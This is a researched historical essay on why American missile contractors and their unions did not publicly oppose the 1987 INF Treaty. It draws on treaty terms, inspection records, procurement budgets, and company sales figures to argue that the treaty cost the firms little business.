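# Why US missile contractors did not fight the 1987 INF Treaty

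## What did the INF Treaty destroy, and who built the missiles?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroying all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never building more. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. Earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries had set ceilings, but this one abolished a whole class of weapons, including two American missiles that had reached Europe only in the 1980s. The companies that built those missiles put up little visible resistance. Whether that is surprising depends largely on what they stood to lose, and therefore on which factories did the work and how much of it they had finished by late 1987.

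### Why the missiles were in Europe

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a ballistic missile transported on a heavy vehicle. It carried three warheads, while older missiles in its class carried one. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* gives its range as 3,100 miles (about 5,000 kilometres), enough to reach any capital in Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. In the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the package of papers sent to the Senate, Secretary of State George Shultz traced the treaty to that deployment. He said the new missiles threatened allies in Europe and Asia and raised doubts about whether the West could still deter a Soviet attack.

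NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision to put American missiles in Western Europe while the United States negotiated with Moscow for a lower and equal balance. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, puts the planned force at 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs) across five countries.

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union would scrap all its missiles of that range. This "zero option" made no progress for years. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep some of their missiles and to count British and French nuclear weapons as American. They walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and came back in January 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the two sides got as far as a ceiling of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. The following February,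 according to a negotiating history by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, the Soviet Union said it was ready for a separate INF agreement. In July 1987 it accepted the zero option.

The treaty also covered missiles with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, because the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 in that range could do many of the SS-20's jobs. American negotiators had wanted limits on them from the start. In the summer of 1987 the Soviet Union offered to remove these missiles from Europe, the United States proposed abolishing them everywhere, and the Soviet Union agreed. The bargain was lopsided, since the United States had no missiles of that range deployed, only old Pershing IAs in storage. West Germany had 72 Pershing IAs with American warheads, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover those warheads. On 26 August 1987 the West German government promised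 to dismantle its missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

### What the treaty required

The treaty covered ground-launched missiles of a type made to deliver a weapon, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's text of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) classes those above 1,000 kilometres as "intermediate-range" and those from 500 to 1,000 as "shorter-range". A new ballistic missile's range was the longest it had reached in testing, and a new cruise missile's was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. The ban applied to conventional as well as nuclear missiles, but not to missiles on ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. That exemption mattered to the manufacturers because the GLCM was the land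 version of the Navy's Tomahawk, which stayed legal.

Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy its intermediate-range ones, together with their launchers and special equipment. From the day the treaty took effect, Article VI banned both sides from producing or flight-testing missiles in either range, and from producing stages or launchers for them. It made no exception for missiles already on the production line, and 30 days after the treaty took effect, no missile in either range could remain at a factory.

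Crews cut GLCM airframes in half lengthwise and sawed off the wings and tails. They burned or blew up the Pershing stages and crushed what remained. *Some Could Become Museum Pieces*, a Los Angeles Times article on the signing, reported that each side could also keep 15 missiles as disarmed exhibits. The nuclear warheads and guidance units were not destroyed. The White House said that destroying them would mean little while both sides remained free to make new ones, that warheads are small and hard to track, and that the United States wanted to keep the fissile material.

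The treaty's main novelty was inspection. The lists covered 31 American sites, in the United States and the five host countries, and 130 Soviet ones. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the Pentagon agency that ran the American side, describes ten-person teams visiting the sites in July and August 1988 to check the number of missiles and launchers against the declared figures. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. International Information Programs, a US government information office, counts 851 American inspections of all kinds over the whole period and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states.

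Inspectors had limited access to the factories. They could visit plants that assembled launchers on the same terms as bases, but not plants that made missiles. The one exception was that each side could keep a permanent watch on the gates of one missile plant. The Americans watched the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, and the Soviets watched Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah. Up to 30 inspectors could live at each site and monitor it around the clock. The United States needed this because Votkinsk also assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. The Soviet Union got to monitor Magna in return. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the job in Utah, which was to check every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile.

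### How many missiles

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The gap in warheads was wider because 654 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried three warheads each.

Documents from the time give other American totals, and the best known is 867. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gave that number to Senator Jesse Helms in March 1988. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) breaks it down into 178 Pershing IAs, 247 Pershing IIs and 442 GLCMs. These figures match the treaty's data annex, which lists what each side held on 1 November 1987 and which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987). Both governments updated their data when the treaty took effect seven months later. The American declaration then listed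 169 Pershing IAs, 234 Pershing IIs and 443 GLCMs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history. That is 846 missiles, 21 fewer than in November.

Most of the Pershing IA gap looks like an inconsistency inside the annex. Its summary total is 178, but the site-by-site entries in the Federation of American Scientists' *Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment* add up to 170: 169 in storage at Pueblo, Colorado, and one in transit. Newspapers that used 170 arrived at a third total, 859. The thirteen Pershing IIs are harder to account for. Test firings may explain a few of them, since flight tests stayed legal until June 1988 and three of the missiles were at the Cape Canaveral test range the previous November, but that is a guess. The Soviet total rose from 1,752 to 1,846. A likely cause is that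 the November total left out 84 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, which the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed and also had to destroy.

### The Pershing II and the GLCM

The Pershing II was a two-stage, solid-fuel ballistic missile, 10.6 metres long and about a metre across, which US Army crews fired from a mobile launcher. It could carry one nuclear warhead about 1,100 miles (1,800 kilometres) in minutes, more than twice as far as the Pershing IA. As the warhead section descended, a radar compared the ground below with a stored image of the target area, and the section manoeuvred to correct its course. From 1983 the Army stationed the missile at three bases in southern West Germany. Each base had 40 missiles by November 1987, including four spares.

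The GLCM (BGM-109G) was in effect a small pilotless jet. It was 6.4 metres long, weighed about a tonne and a half with fuel, and carried one nuclear warhead up to 1,550 miles (2,500 kilometres), a flight that took hours. Each truck-borne launcher held four missiles. By November 1987 the Air Force had 309 missiles at five bases, with the most at Comiso in Sicily (108) and Greenham Common in England (101). A sixth base, at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, still had none.

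### Who built what, and where

A prime contractor holds the main government contract for a weapon and hires the subcontractors. Martin Marietta was the prime contractor for the Pershing II. General Dynamics was the prime contractor for the GLCM, through its Convair division in San Diego, and McDonnell Douglas was the second producer. The treaty's site list, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes some of their plants and omits others.

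| Company | Work | Plant | On the treaty's list? | Soviet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Marietta | Prime contractor, Pershing II | Orlando, Florida | No | None |
| Martin Marietta | Pershing launchers | Middle River, Maryland | Yes, as a launcher plant | Ordinary inspections |
| Hercules | Rocket motors for both Pershing II stages | Magna, Utah | Yes, as a missile plant | Permanent watch at the gates |
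| Goodyear | Pershing II radar guidance | Akron, Ohio | No | None |
| General Dynamics | GLCM | Kearney Mesa, San Diego | Yes, as a missile plant | None |
| General Dynamics | GLCM launchers | Air Force Plant 19, San Diego | Yes, as a launcher plant | Ordinary inspections |
| McDonnell Douglas | GLCM, second producer | Titusville, Florida | Yes, as a missile plant | None |

Martin Marietta ran the Pershing programme from Orlando, but Orlando is not on the list, probably because of how the treaty counted ballistic missiles. If a missile travelled in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile, and the Pershing II's stages came from Utah. Goodyear's absence is easier to explain, because the treaty did not cover guidance units. The old Pershing IA had its own entry, the Army's Longhorn ammunition plant in Texas, where the Army later destroyed those missiles.

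Soviet inspections, which might have led the companies to object, hardly affected their assembly lines. Inspectors were barred from both GLCM assembly plants and from Orlando. Only Hercules had resident inspectors, and they stayed at the perimeter.

### How the Pentagon buys missiles

Congress funds missiles one fiscal year at a time. The Army or the Air Force requests a number of missiles in its budget, Congress votes the procurement money, and the service signs a contract with the prime contractor for that year's batch. The prime contractor then orders parts, some of which (rocket motors, guidance units) take many months to make, and assembles the missiles as the parts arrive. Deliveries follow a year or more after the vote, so a production line stays busy for some time after the last funded order, and the company can tell well in advance that the work will run out.

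Prices are also hard to control because often only one company can build a given missile. GAO's *Contractor Cost Estimating Systems* reports that the Pentagon awarded about $82 billion in contracts without price competition in fiscal 1986. In such cases officials negotiate from the company's own cost data, which the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires to be accurate and complete. The Pentagon bought the Pershing II this way, and GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1987) found overstated material prices in one of the missile's contracts. The Pentagon can also qualify a second producer, divide each year's order between the two companies, and use the size of the shares to press both on price. It did this when it had McDonnell Douglas build a missile that General Dynamics had designed.

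Congress had almost finished paying for both missiles by the time the production ban took effect in June 1988. In September 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missiles Under Accord Are More Expensive* reported a tally by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group that tracked nuclear weapons spending. All 108 planned Pershing IIs were in place. Only about 240 of the 464 planned cruise missiles had reached their bases, but almost all the rest had been built. On 1 November, 52 cruise missiles were at Titusville, 48 at Kearney Mesa and two at Air Force Plant 19. The council estimated that completing both programmes would take another $254 million, on top of the nearly $6 billion already spent.

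## What did the contractors do when the treaty came?

No public statement against the INF Treaty by Martin Marietta, General Dynamics, McDonnell Douglas, Hercules or their unions has surfaced in the newspaper and trade coverage of 1987 and 1988. One may still exist, most likely in the Senate hearings of early 1988, the companies' annual reports or the Orlando papers. The press did report how the companies and their towns behaved, mostly because reporters wanted to see what would happen when Soviet inspectors arrived at American arms plants.

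### The factory towns

Three weeks after the signing, the columnist Robert Wagman reported from Magna, Utah, in the Altus Times (1987). The Hercules plant outside the town employed more than 4,000 people from the Salt Lake area. Wagman wrote that everyone in the mostly unionised town seemed to favour the treaty and its inspections, though some planned to watch the Soviets for spying. A sign outside the hardware store announced the Soviets' arrival and advised customers to arm themselves with a bazooka, and inside the owner was giving away Bazooka bubble gum. Time magazine also found the town unfazed.

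Wagman, a columnist, wrote that inspections at the Middle River launcher plant in Maryland were "fine with the folks at Martin Marietta", although nobody understood why the Soviets wanted to come, since the plant was making aircraft tail sections and thrust reversers. Wagman was giving impressions and named no company official, and a manager who disliked the treaty might not have told a reporter.

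By then Hercules had no Pershing work left at Magna to defend. It had made the missile's rocket motors there since 1982 and stopped in June 1987, six months before the signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The treaty put a Soviet post at the gate of a working factory. Harahan, in a chapter that the Federation reproduces, describes a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, that enclosed 185 acres, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. All employees and senior managers had training on the treaty and on security. In June 1988 General Roland Lajoie, who ran the Pentagon's inspection agency, praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. Harahan does not explain the difficulty, but the company may have been reluctant or just had too little time.

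Utah's two senators raised objections. Wagman reported that Jake Garn would not approve the treaty until he was sure that Americans at Votkinsk would have the same access and freedom as Soviets at Magna. Deseret News' *Work Done, 151 Russian Inspectors to Go Home* reported 13 years later that Orrin Hatch had predicted the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents and had worried about the defence companies within the 31 miles they could travel. His worry about spying on other weapons work is the closest the coverage comes to an industry complaint. Companies may have raised it with him, or he may have thought of it himself. When 22 inspectors landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988, Magna schoolchildren met them with a banner and a gift of 1,000 paper cranes they had folded, according to Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors*.

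The trade press was already considering what would replace the missiles. Aviation Week (1987) titled its editorial on the summit "Beating Swords into Swords?" and reported that defence analysts expected the treaty to speed up a race in advanced conventional weapons.

The treaty was about to abolish the targets of one Pentagon programme, which was developing interceptors against short- and medium-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23. The programme's supporters found new reasons for the interceptors rather than attacking the treaty. In the weeks before the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Insurance’ Despite Arms Pact* reported their arguments that the Soviet Union might cheat and that Israel faced Soviet-built missiles in Syria. Congress added $75 million. The people quoted were officers, officials and congressional aides, so the episode is only indirect evidence about contractors,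 but it suggests that redirecting a programme was much easier than fighting the president's treaty.

### Convair and the Soviet inspectors

The fullest account of a contractor dealing with the treaty comes from San Diego, where Air Force Plant 19 had made the GLCM's launchers. When George Roos, vice-president for human resources at General Dynamics' Convair division, learned that Soviet inspectors could visit the plant at short notice, he signed up for Russian lessons. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that he also took a course on the treaty at a defence institute in Washington, sent several key employees on a crash course in Soviet affairs, and wrote a detailed plan for handling a visit. He told the newspaper that the company at first thought the inspections "could be real bad news if improperly handled", and that one diplomatic incident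 would put General Dynamics "in the soup". He decided to treat the inspectors as distinguished guests and make each visit "a non-event".

American officials had 24 hours' notice of an inspection, but the company had only four. In those four hours, Convair staff opened a small compound in a Plant 19 car park, with half a dozen trailers for sleeping and meetings and a large tent for meals. A cook came over from the Kearney Mesa plant and served up to four meals a day, including charcoal-broiled swordfish and occasionally borscht. The company turned down a request for vodka. Each visitor got toiletries, a San Diego Zoo T-shirt and four stamped postcards.

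The first inspection came on 3 July 1988. The Defense Department called at 3:30 a.m., Roos was in his office soon after five, and the Soviet team landed at 6:30. Its leader spoke no English and the American officer who met him spoke no Russian, so Roos tried speaking Russian himself, and the leader grinned. After an hour's briefing, the teams searched the 1.6-million-square-foot complex with tape measures and scales for anything whose size and shape could make it part of a GLCM system. If an inspector wanted a box opened and the company refused, an American took two photographs of it for the report.

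Roos believed this was the first Soviet inspection under the treaty and that news of the welcome set the tone for later inspections in both countries. It may not have been the first, because the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported 70 inspectors taking up positions at six western sites that weekend.

The visits caused General Dynamics little disruption or expense. Few employees were at work on the holiday weekend, production continued through the next two inspections, and the Defense Department later reimbursed the company. The reasons Roos gave were about keeping the company out of trouble. The newspaper printed no opinion from him on whether the treaty was a good idea.

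Some companies earned money by carrying out the treaty. In June 1988 a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft won a $1.8 million contract to supply up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors at Votkinsk. Thiokol, a rocket-motor maker, said it had destroyed the Pershing stockpile, and Deseret News' *Thiokol Crew to Dismantle Russian Arms* (1993) called missile destruction a lucrative business for aerospace companies. Hercules also sought this business. The Hughes contract was tiny compared with the cost of the two missile programmes, so such work is very unlikely to explain why the industry accepted the treaty.

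### The Pershing staff

Employees at Martin Marietta's Orlando plant were proud of the Pershing II and had defended it in public before the treaty. In 1982 the *Orlando Sentinel* ran cartoons mocking the missile's test flights, and employees replied with a cartoon of their own, which the newspaper printed that November. Orlando Memory's *Pershing II Missile Cartoons Fire at Cape Tests, Martin Employees Fire Back!* reproduces the exchange. The missile also drew protest in the city, where about 500 people marched in the rain in October 1983 under the slogan "Halt the Pershing at its source", according to Bernstein's *Demonstrating at Weapon World* (1983). These events took place at least four years before the treaty and do not show how employees reacted to it in 1987.

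Donald Hickman, who ran the Pershing II programme at Martin Marietta for six or seven years, discussed the treaty in a 2014 interview for the local history project Orlando Memory (*Donald Hickman*). He said that the whole point had been to get the SS-20 out of the Soviet arsenal, and that Reagan had traded the Pershing IIs for that, which "was a big deal". In an earlier downturn, the Orlando payroll had fallen from about 12,000 to 3,000 and Hickman had had to lay off good friends, yet he voiced no complaint about the treaty.

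Lockheed Martin, the successor company, goes further and credits the missile with the treaty. Its history *The Pershing Missile* (2020) quotes George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, who said at Longhorn, Texas, in 1988 that without the deployment "there would not be an INF treaty today". Hickman's interview and the company's account both date from decades later, when nobody had a job to lose, but Bush's speech shows that the administration was offering this explanation in 1988. The explanation flattered the people who built the Pershing II, because it treated the scrapping of the missile as proof that it had worked.

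### The unions

In July 1987, the month the Soviet Union accepted the zero option, 4,000 Convair machinists went on strike over pay, including workers on the Tomahawk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics to Replace Strikers*, the company had offered lump sums totalling $4,800 over three years with no general wage increase, and a pension of $23 a month for each year of service, compared with $26 at Lockheed. Convair began advertising for 3,000 permanent replacements. Neither side mentioned the arms talks in the article.

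The missile workers' national union, the International Association of Machinists, had argued for years that the country should spend less on weapons. In Facing South's *Economic Extortion* (1982), a union speaker called for curbing military spending and for "economic conversion", a planned move of defence plants and workers into civilian production. William Winpisinger, the union's president from 1977 to 1989, was a peace campaigner (Peace Economy Project, *William Winpisinger*). Members who built missiles may not have shared his views, but a local lodge that wanted to oppose the treaty could expect no help from national headquarters.

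The unions' silence on the INF Treaty is better evidence of indifference, or even approval, than the companies' silence is, because fear of the employer does not explain it. Such fear could stop a union from supporting disarmament. *A Disarming Solution* (Closson 1988) quotes a union official who represented over 4,000 defence workers at the FMC plant in San Jose, California, and who said that if the union backed a proposed city ordinance on conversion planning, "the company will take it out of our hides". But a union that opposed the treaty would have been on the same side as a company trying to save its missile, so it would have had no such reason to stay silent.

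### What the companies' silence proves

Contractors could lobby hard when they wanted to. Closson, who ran a California group that campaigned for conversion, reports that in 1986 the chairman of Lockheed sent each of its 86,000 employees three letters urging support for Reagan's budget, already prepared in the employee's name and addressed to two senators and a representative. Closson also reports that the political action committees of the ten largest defence contractors gave nearly $3 million to congressional candidates in that year's elections. When activists in Sonoma County, California, put a nuclear-free zone on the ballot, their opponents raised over $400,000 through a national consortium of weapons contractors.

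Lockheed was supporting Reagan's budget and the Sonoma consortium was fighting local activists, so neither campaign opposed the president. Opposing the INF Treaty would have meant campaigning against Reagan. He was due to speak about the treaty at Martin Marietta's Denver plant two weeks before the signing, according to a draft in the Reagan Library's *Presidential Address* (1987).

The US government was the only buyer of the Pershing II and the GLCM, and of most of what these companies hoped to sell next. The president proposes the defence budget and the armed services award the contracts. Even McDonnell Douglas, which also made airliners, got 47% of its revenue and 98% of its profits from military sales in 1985, according to Closson. A company that campaigned against the treaty would have been opposing the people who decided its future orders, in defence of a missile that Congress had almost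 finished paying for.

General Dynamics had another reason to be cautious. The Congressional Research Service (1985) listed several allegations against the company, including security violations and fraud over cost overruns on 18 attack submarines.

The single-buyer argument is inferred from how the Pentagon buys weapons, without testimony from any executive. Its weakness is that it predicts a company would stay silent whether or not the company minded losing the work.

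Private lobbying is another matter because it could leave little trace, as Hickman's interview shows. When he ran the Pershing programme, he said, "my main job was keeping it sold". Once, in Washington, he learned that the programme had lost all its funds for the following year. People there asked who knew the NATO general in charge of nuclear weapons. Hickman did, so he went to Brussels to get the general to tell Washington how much NATO needed the missile. He gave no date for the trip. No lobbying register would have recorded it, because the 1946 federal law then in force covered only direct contact with members of Congress, and many lobbyists ignored even that. But the method needed a customer who still wanted the weapon, and by late 1987 the president had agreed to scrap it.

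Five years after the treaty, companies, unions and politicians in San Diego organised openly when the city's missile work was at risk. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the mayor announced a task force that August, bringing together members of Congress, the city council, the chamber of commerce, Hughes Aircraft and the Machinists, who by then represented 1,200 General Dynamics workers. The missile was apparently the Tomahawk. The San Diego group was competing for future orders, and no president's treaty stood in the way. Neither was true of the GLCM in 1987, so the comparison cannot show which difference kept people quiet.

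Company files could show whether the contractors were indifferent to the treaty or minded it but thought it prudent to keep quiet. Indifferent executives would have planned for the end of production as they did for the end of any order, with little reason to discuss the politics. Executives who minded might have left memos weighing the risk of speaking out, or letters asking senators and Pentagon officials for a later deadline or an exemption for conventional versions of the missile. Campaign finance records offer a rougher test, since political action committees had to report their gifts. If more of the contractors' money went to senators who opposed the treaty in early 1988 than in earlier years, that would point to private opposition. The comparison with earlier years is needed because those senators mostly favoured high defence spending and would have received some of that money anyway.

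*Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the disarmament group NuclearBan.US, suggests that boycotts and divestment by cities and counties were another source of pressure. But any reason for caution matters only if a company had something to gain by speaking up. A company that stood to lose little from the treaty would have kept quiet whoever its customers were.

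## How much business did the contractors lose?

The treaty took very little business from the missile makers. Congress had paid for its last Pershing IIs more than two years before the signing, and for its last GLCMs in the budget year that ended ten weeks before it. The spending the treaty cancelled was less than 4% of a year's sales for either prime contractor, even assuming the company would have received all of it. Some plants depended on the missiles much more than their parent companies did, but no layoffs blamed on the treaty have surfaced in Orlando or San Diego.

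### Yearly orders

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the federal budget for Congress, listed the major weapons funded since 1974 in its *Total Quantities and Unit Procurement Cost Tables 1974-1995* (1994). The figures are for fiscal years, which run from October to September. Costs are in each year's dollars and leave out the first stock of spare parts.

| Fiscal year | Pershing IIs ordered | Cost ($ million) | GLCMs ordered | Cost ($ million) |
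|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 163 |
| 1982 | 21 | 192 | 54 | 312 |
| 1983 | 91 | 443 | 84 | 455 |
| 1984 | 70 | 404 | 120 | 579 |
| 1985 | 70 | 370 | 120 | 569 |
| 1986 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 474 |
| 1987 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 120 |
| 1988 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 252 | 1,409 | 560 | 2,672 |

The last funded order for the Pershing II came in fiscal 1985, which ended that September. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only in January 1985 to resume talks, and Moscow did not accept the zero option until July 1987, so the treaty cannot be why the orders stopped. More likely, the Army had bought what it planned to buy. The Federation of American Scientists dates the missile's full operational capability in Europe to 13 December 1985.

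The treaty's effect on GLCM orders is less clear. The last funded order came in fiscal 1987. Congress did not settle the fiscal 1988 budget until late December 1987, two weeks after the signing, so the treaty may partly explain why no missiles were funded for 1988. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had already taken the treaty's savings out of their amended request for that year. Without the treaty, the Air Force might have bought a few more missiles, but probably not many. It had already ordered 96 more than the 464 it planned to deploy, and its yearly orders had been shrinking since 1985.

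Most of the GLCM money was also gone before the treaty. Between fiscal 1986 and fiscal 1987 the number of missiles ordered fell by a fifth, but the total cost fell by three-quarters, from $474 million to $120 million. The cost per missile fell from about $5 million to $1.6 million, probably because earlier budgets also paid for launchers, control centres and other ground equipment, which the Air Force had to buy only once. Fiscal 1987 began in October 1986, the month of the Reykjavik summit, but the Pentagon had drafted that year's budget many months earlier.

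### What was still undelivered

By the time the treaty was signed, the Army had received nearly all its Pershing IIs. It declared 247 in November 1987, five fewer than Congress had funded, and test firings could easily account for the difference. Hercules made its last motors for the missile in June 1987, 21 months after fiscal 1985 ended, which suggests that a production line can run for well over a year on its last order.

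More of the GLCMs were unfinished. The Air Force declared 442 in November 1987, 118 fewer than Congress had funded, and 102 of those were still at plants in Titusville and San Diego. Some of the other 118 had presumably flown in tests, and others had probably not been completed, given the usual lag between order and delivery.

According to GAO, the Air Force had $114 million worth of GLCM parts and subassemblies that it would pass to the Navy for the sea-launched cruise missile. That is close to the $120 million that Congress had paid for the last 76 GLCMs, so much of the final order may never have become finished GLCMs. The manufacturers had already sold these parts, but the Navy would then need fewer new ones.

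Published totals for the two missiles differ because writers count different things. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts 120 Pershing IIs deployed in Germany, the planned 108 plus spares. The Army destroyed 234, and Congress had funded 252. The GLCM plan was for 464 missiles, and Congress funded 560.

The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that the Energy Department had paid for about 120 warheads for the Pershing II and about 485 for the GLCM, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both figures are close to the number of missiles planned for deployment but below the number ordered. Missile orders are the better measure of the contractors' business, because a company was paid for a missile whether the military deployed it, stored it or test-fired it.

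### What the treaty saved the Pentagon

In March 1988 GAO reported that the approved cost of the two programmes through fiscal 1987 was $2.60 billion for the Pershing II and $3.45 billion for the GLCM.

| Cost through fiscal 1987 ($ million) | Procurement | Research, development and testing | Modifications to missiles in service | Military construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 1,763.4 | 692.4 | 137.0 | 3.8 | 2,596.6 |
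| GLCM | 2,720.7 | 383.7 | 22.8 | 324.8 | 3,452.0 |

The GAO's procurement figures are higher than the CBO's, by $354 million for the Pershing II and $49 million for the GLCM. The CBO left out spare parts, which probably explains some of the difference.

The Natural Resources Defense Council had published similar figures the previous September. Its GLCM total was also $3.45 billion, but its Pershing II total was $2.46 billion, and the difference from GAO's figure matches the $137 million for modifications. The council's best-known number, $7.5 billion for both missiles, is higher because it also includes more than $1.3 billion that the Energy Department spent on warheads, as well as spending on bases by the United States and its allies.

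The Pentagon had already committed that money by 1988, so the contractors lost what it had still planned to spend. The Pentagon estimated that if the treaty was ratified by 1 April 1988, it would avoid spending $219 million in fiscal 1988 and $240 million in fiscal 1989 on the two missiles combined. These estimates excluded the cost of inspections and of destroying the missiles.

The Army had planned to keep the Pershing until 1995, so it estimated its savings on that missile alone over a longer period. It expected to avoid spending $1,222.9 million in the seven and a half years from April 1988. Of this, $918.5 million was for operations and maintenance, $241.9 million for procurement and $62.5 million for research and development. The Air Force did not give GAO a similar estimate for the GLCM.

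Much of this money would not have gone to missile companies. Three-quarters of the Army's saving was in operations and maintenance, which pays for the daily running of units. Contractors can earn part of that budget by repairing equipment and supplying parts, but it also covers fuel, transport and civilian staff. Procurement is the closest match to a manufacturer's sales. Congress had funded no new Pershing IIs after fiscal 1985, so the $241.9 million saved in procurement was probably for modifications, replacement parts and ground equipment.

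### The loss as a share of company sales

Martin Marietta had net sales of $4.75 billion in 1986, according to a company profile in the Reagan Library's *11/24/1987 Denver*, a folder of background papers for the president's speech at the company's Denver plant. The avoided procurement of $241.9 million, spread over seven and a half years, comes to about $32 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the company's 1986 sales, assuming every dollar would have gone to Martin Marietta.

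Counting all the Army's expected savings, about $163 million a year, raises the share to 3.4%. That is certainly too high, because it counts the Army's fuel bills as company sales. In fiscal 1983, a peak production year, Congress provided $443 million for Pershing IIs, equal to 9.3% of the company's 1986 sales. The share of 1983 sales may have been higher, since the company was probably smaller then, but that business had ended before the treaty.

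General Dynamics had revenue of $8.9 billion in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics earned a record $437.3 million* (1988). The table below uses the last GLCM order and the Pentagon's estimate for fiscal 1989 because the Air Force made no long-term estimate. The Pentagon's estimate covers both missiles, so it overstates the GLCM's share.

| Company and measure | Amount in a year | Share of 1986 sales |
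|---|---|---|
| Martin Marietta, avoided Pershing procurement | $32 million | 0.7% |
| Martin Marietta, all avoided Pershing costs | $163 million | 3.4% |
| Martin Marietta, peak order (fiscal 1983) | $443 million | 9.3% |
| General Dynamics, last GLCM order (fiscal 1987) | $120 million | 1.3% |
| General Dynamics, avoided costs of both missiles (fiscal 1989) | $240 million | 2.7% |
| General Dynamics, peak order (fiscal 1984) | $579 million | 6.5% |

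The percentages for General Dynamics are all too high, because McDonnell Douglas built some of the missiles and the CBO did not split the yearly orders between the two companies. This also makes it hard to work out a percentage for McDonnell Douglas. Counting only military business changes little. The Los Angeles Times reported that General Dynamics won $8 billion of Pentagon contracts in 1986, and $240 million is 3% of that.

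Martin Marietta's Pershing sales also included money it paid to Hercules for the motors and Goodyear for the radar guidance. The company's net earnings in 1986 were $202 million, a little over 4% of sales. If the avoided procurement had earned the same margin, the lost profit would have been about $1.4 million a year. Missile contracts awarded without competition may have earned more than the company's average, but even at three times that margin the loss would have been only about $4 million a year.

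The calculation leaves out missiles nobody had yet ordered. The treaty was permanent and covered conventional weapons, so it also ended any chance of selling a conventional GLCM or a successor to the Pershing II. Those sales might have been worth more than anything in the table. Their loss is the best reason to think the companies lost more than the budget figures suggest, although in 1987 such missiles were only prospects, competing for money with everything else the services wanted.

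The companies' results for 1987 show no sign of damage. Martin Marietta's sales rose to a record $5.165 billion, and all four of its business groups increased their sales and earnings, including the one that made missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Corp. reported 1987 earnings of* (1988). The $413 million increase in sales was almost as large as the Pershing II's best yearly order. At the end of December, three weeks after the signing, the company had a record $10.8 billion in undelivered orders, about 45 times the Pershing procurement spending that the Army expected to avoid through 1995.

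General Dynamics went from a loss of $52.5 million in 1986 to a record profit of $437.3 million in 1987. The 1986 loss came from a $420 million write-off on its purchase of Cessna, the aircraft maker. That write-off was three and a half times the value of the last GLCM order. The F-16 fighter mattered far more to the company than the GLCM did. Congress provided $2.64 billion for F-16s in fiscal 1987, 22 times what it provided for GLCMs, and Texas Monthly later called the F-16 the company's most important and most profitable contract.

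### Plants, subcontractors and workers

A loss of 1% for a company can still be a large loss for one of its plants. Closson argued in early 1988 that workers and towns were "hostages to Pentagon spending", and estimated that an abrupt nuclear freeze would put over 200,000 defence workers out of work in California alone. The jobs of several hundred thousand more people who served those plants and their employees would also be at risk. But a freeze would have stopped work on nuclear weapons of every kind, while the INF Treaty eliminated two missiles whose orders were already running out.

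General Dynamics' Convair division in San Diego depended much more on cruise missiles than the company as a whole did. In 1982 about 2,000 of the division's 8,400 employees worked on the Tomahawk, according to the San Diego Reader. By July 1987 the division employed 8,800 people, more than half of the company's workforce in the city, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the GLCM had been the only version of the Tomahawk, the treaty could have badly hurt the plant's business.

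Navy orders for the sea-launched Tomahawk were growing. In 1991, four years after the last order for the ground-launched version (GLCM), Convair still had about 2,000 workers making Tomahawks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Some workers may have lost their jobs between the 1982 and 1991 counts. The 1982 count predates the largest GLCM orders, so the workforce may have grown in the mid-1980s and then shrunk again. If so, the drop was small enough to go unnoticed, or the company moved people to other work.

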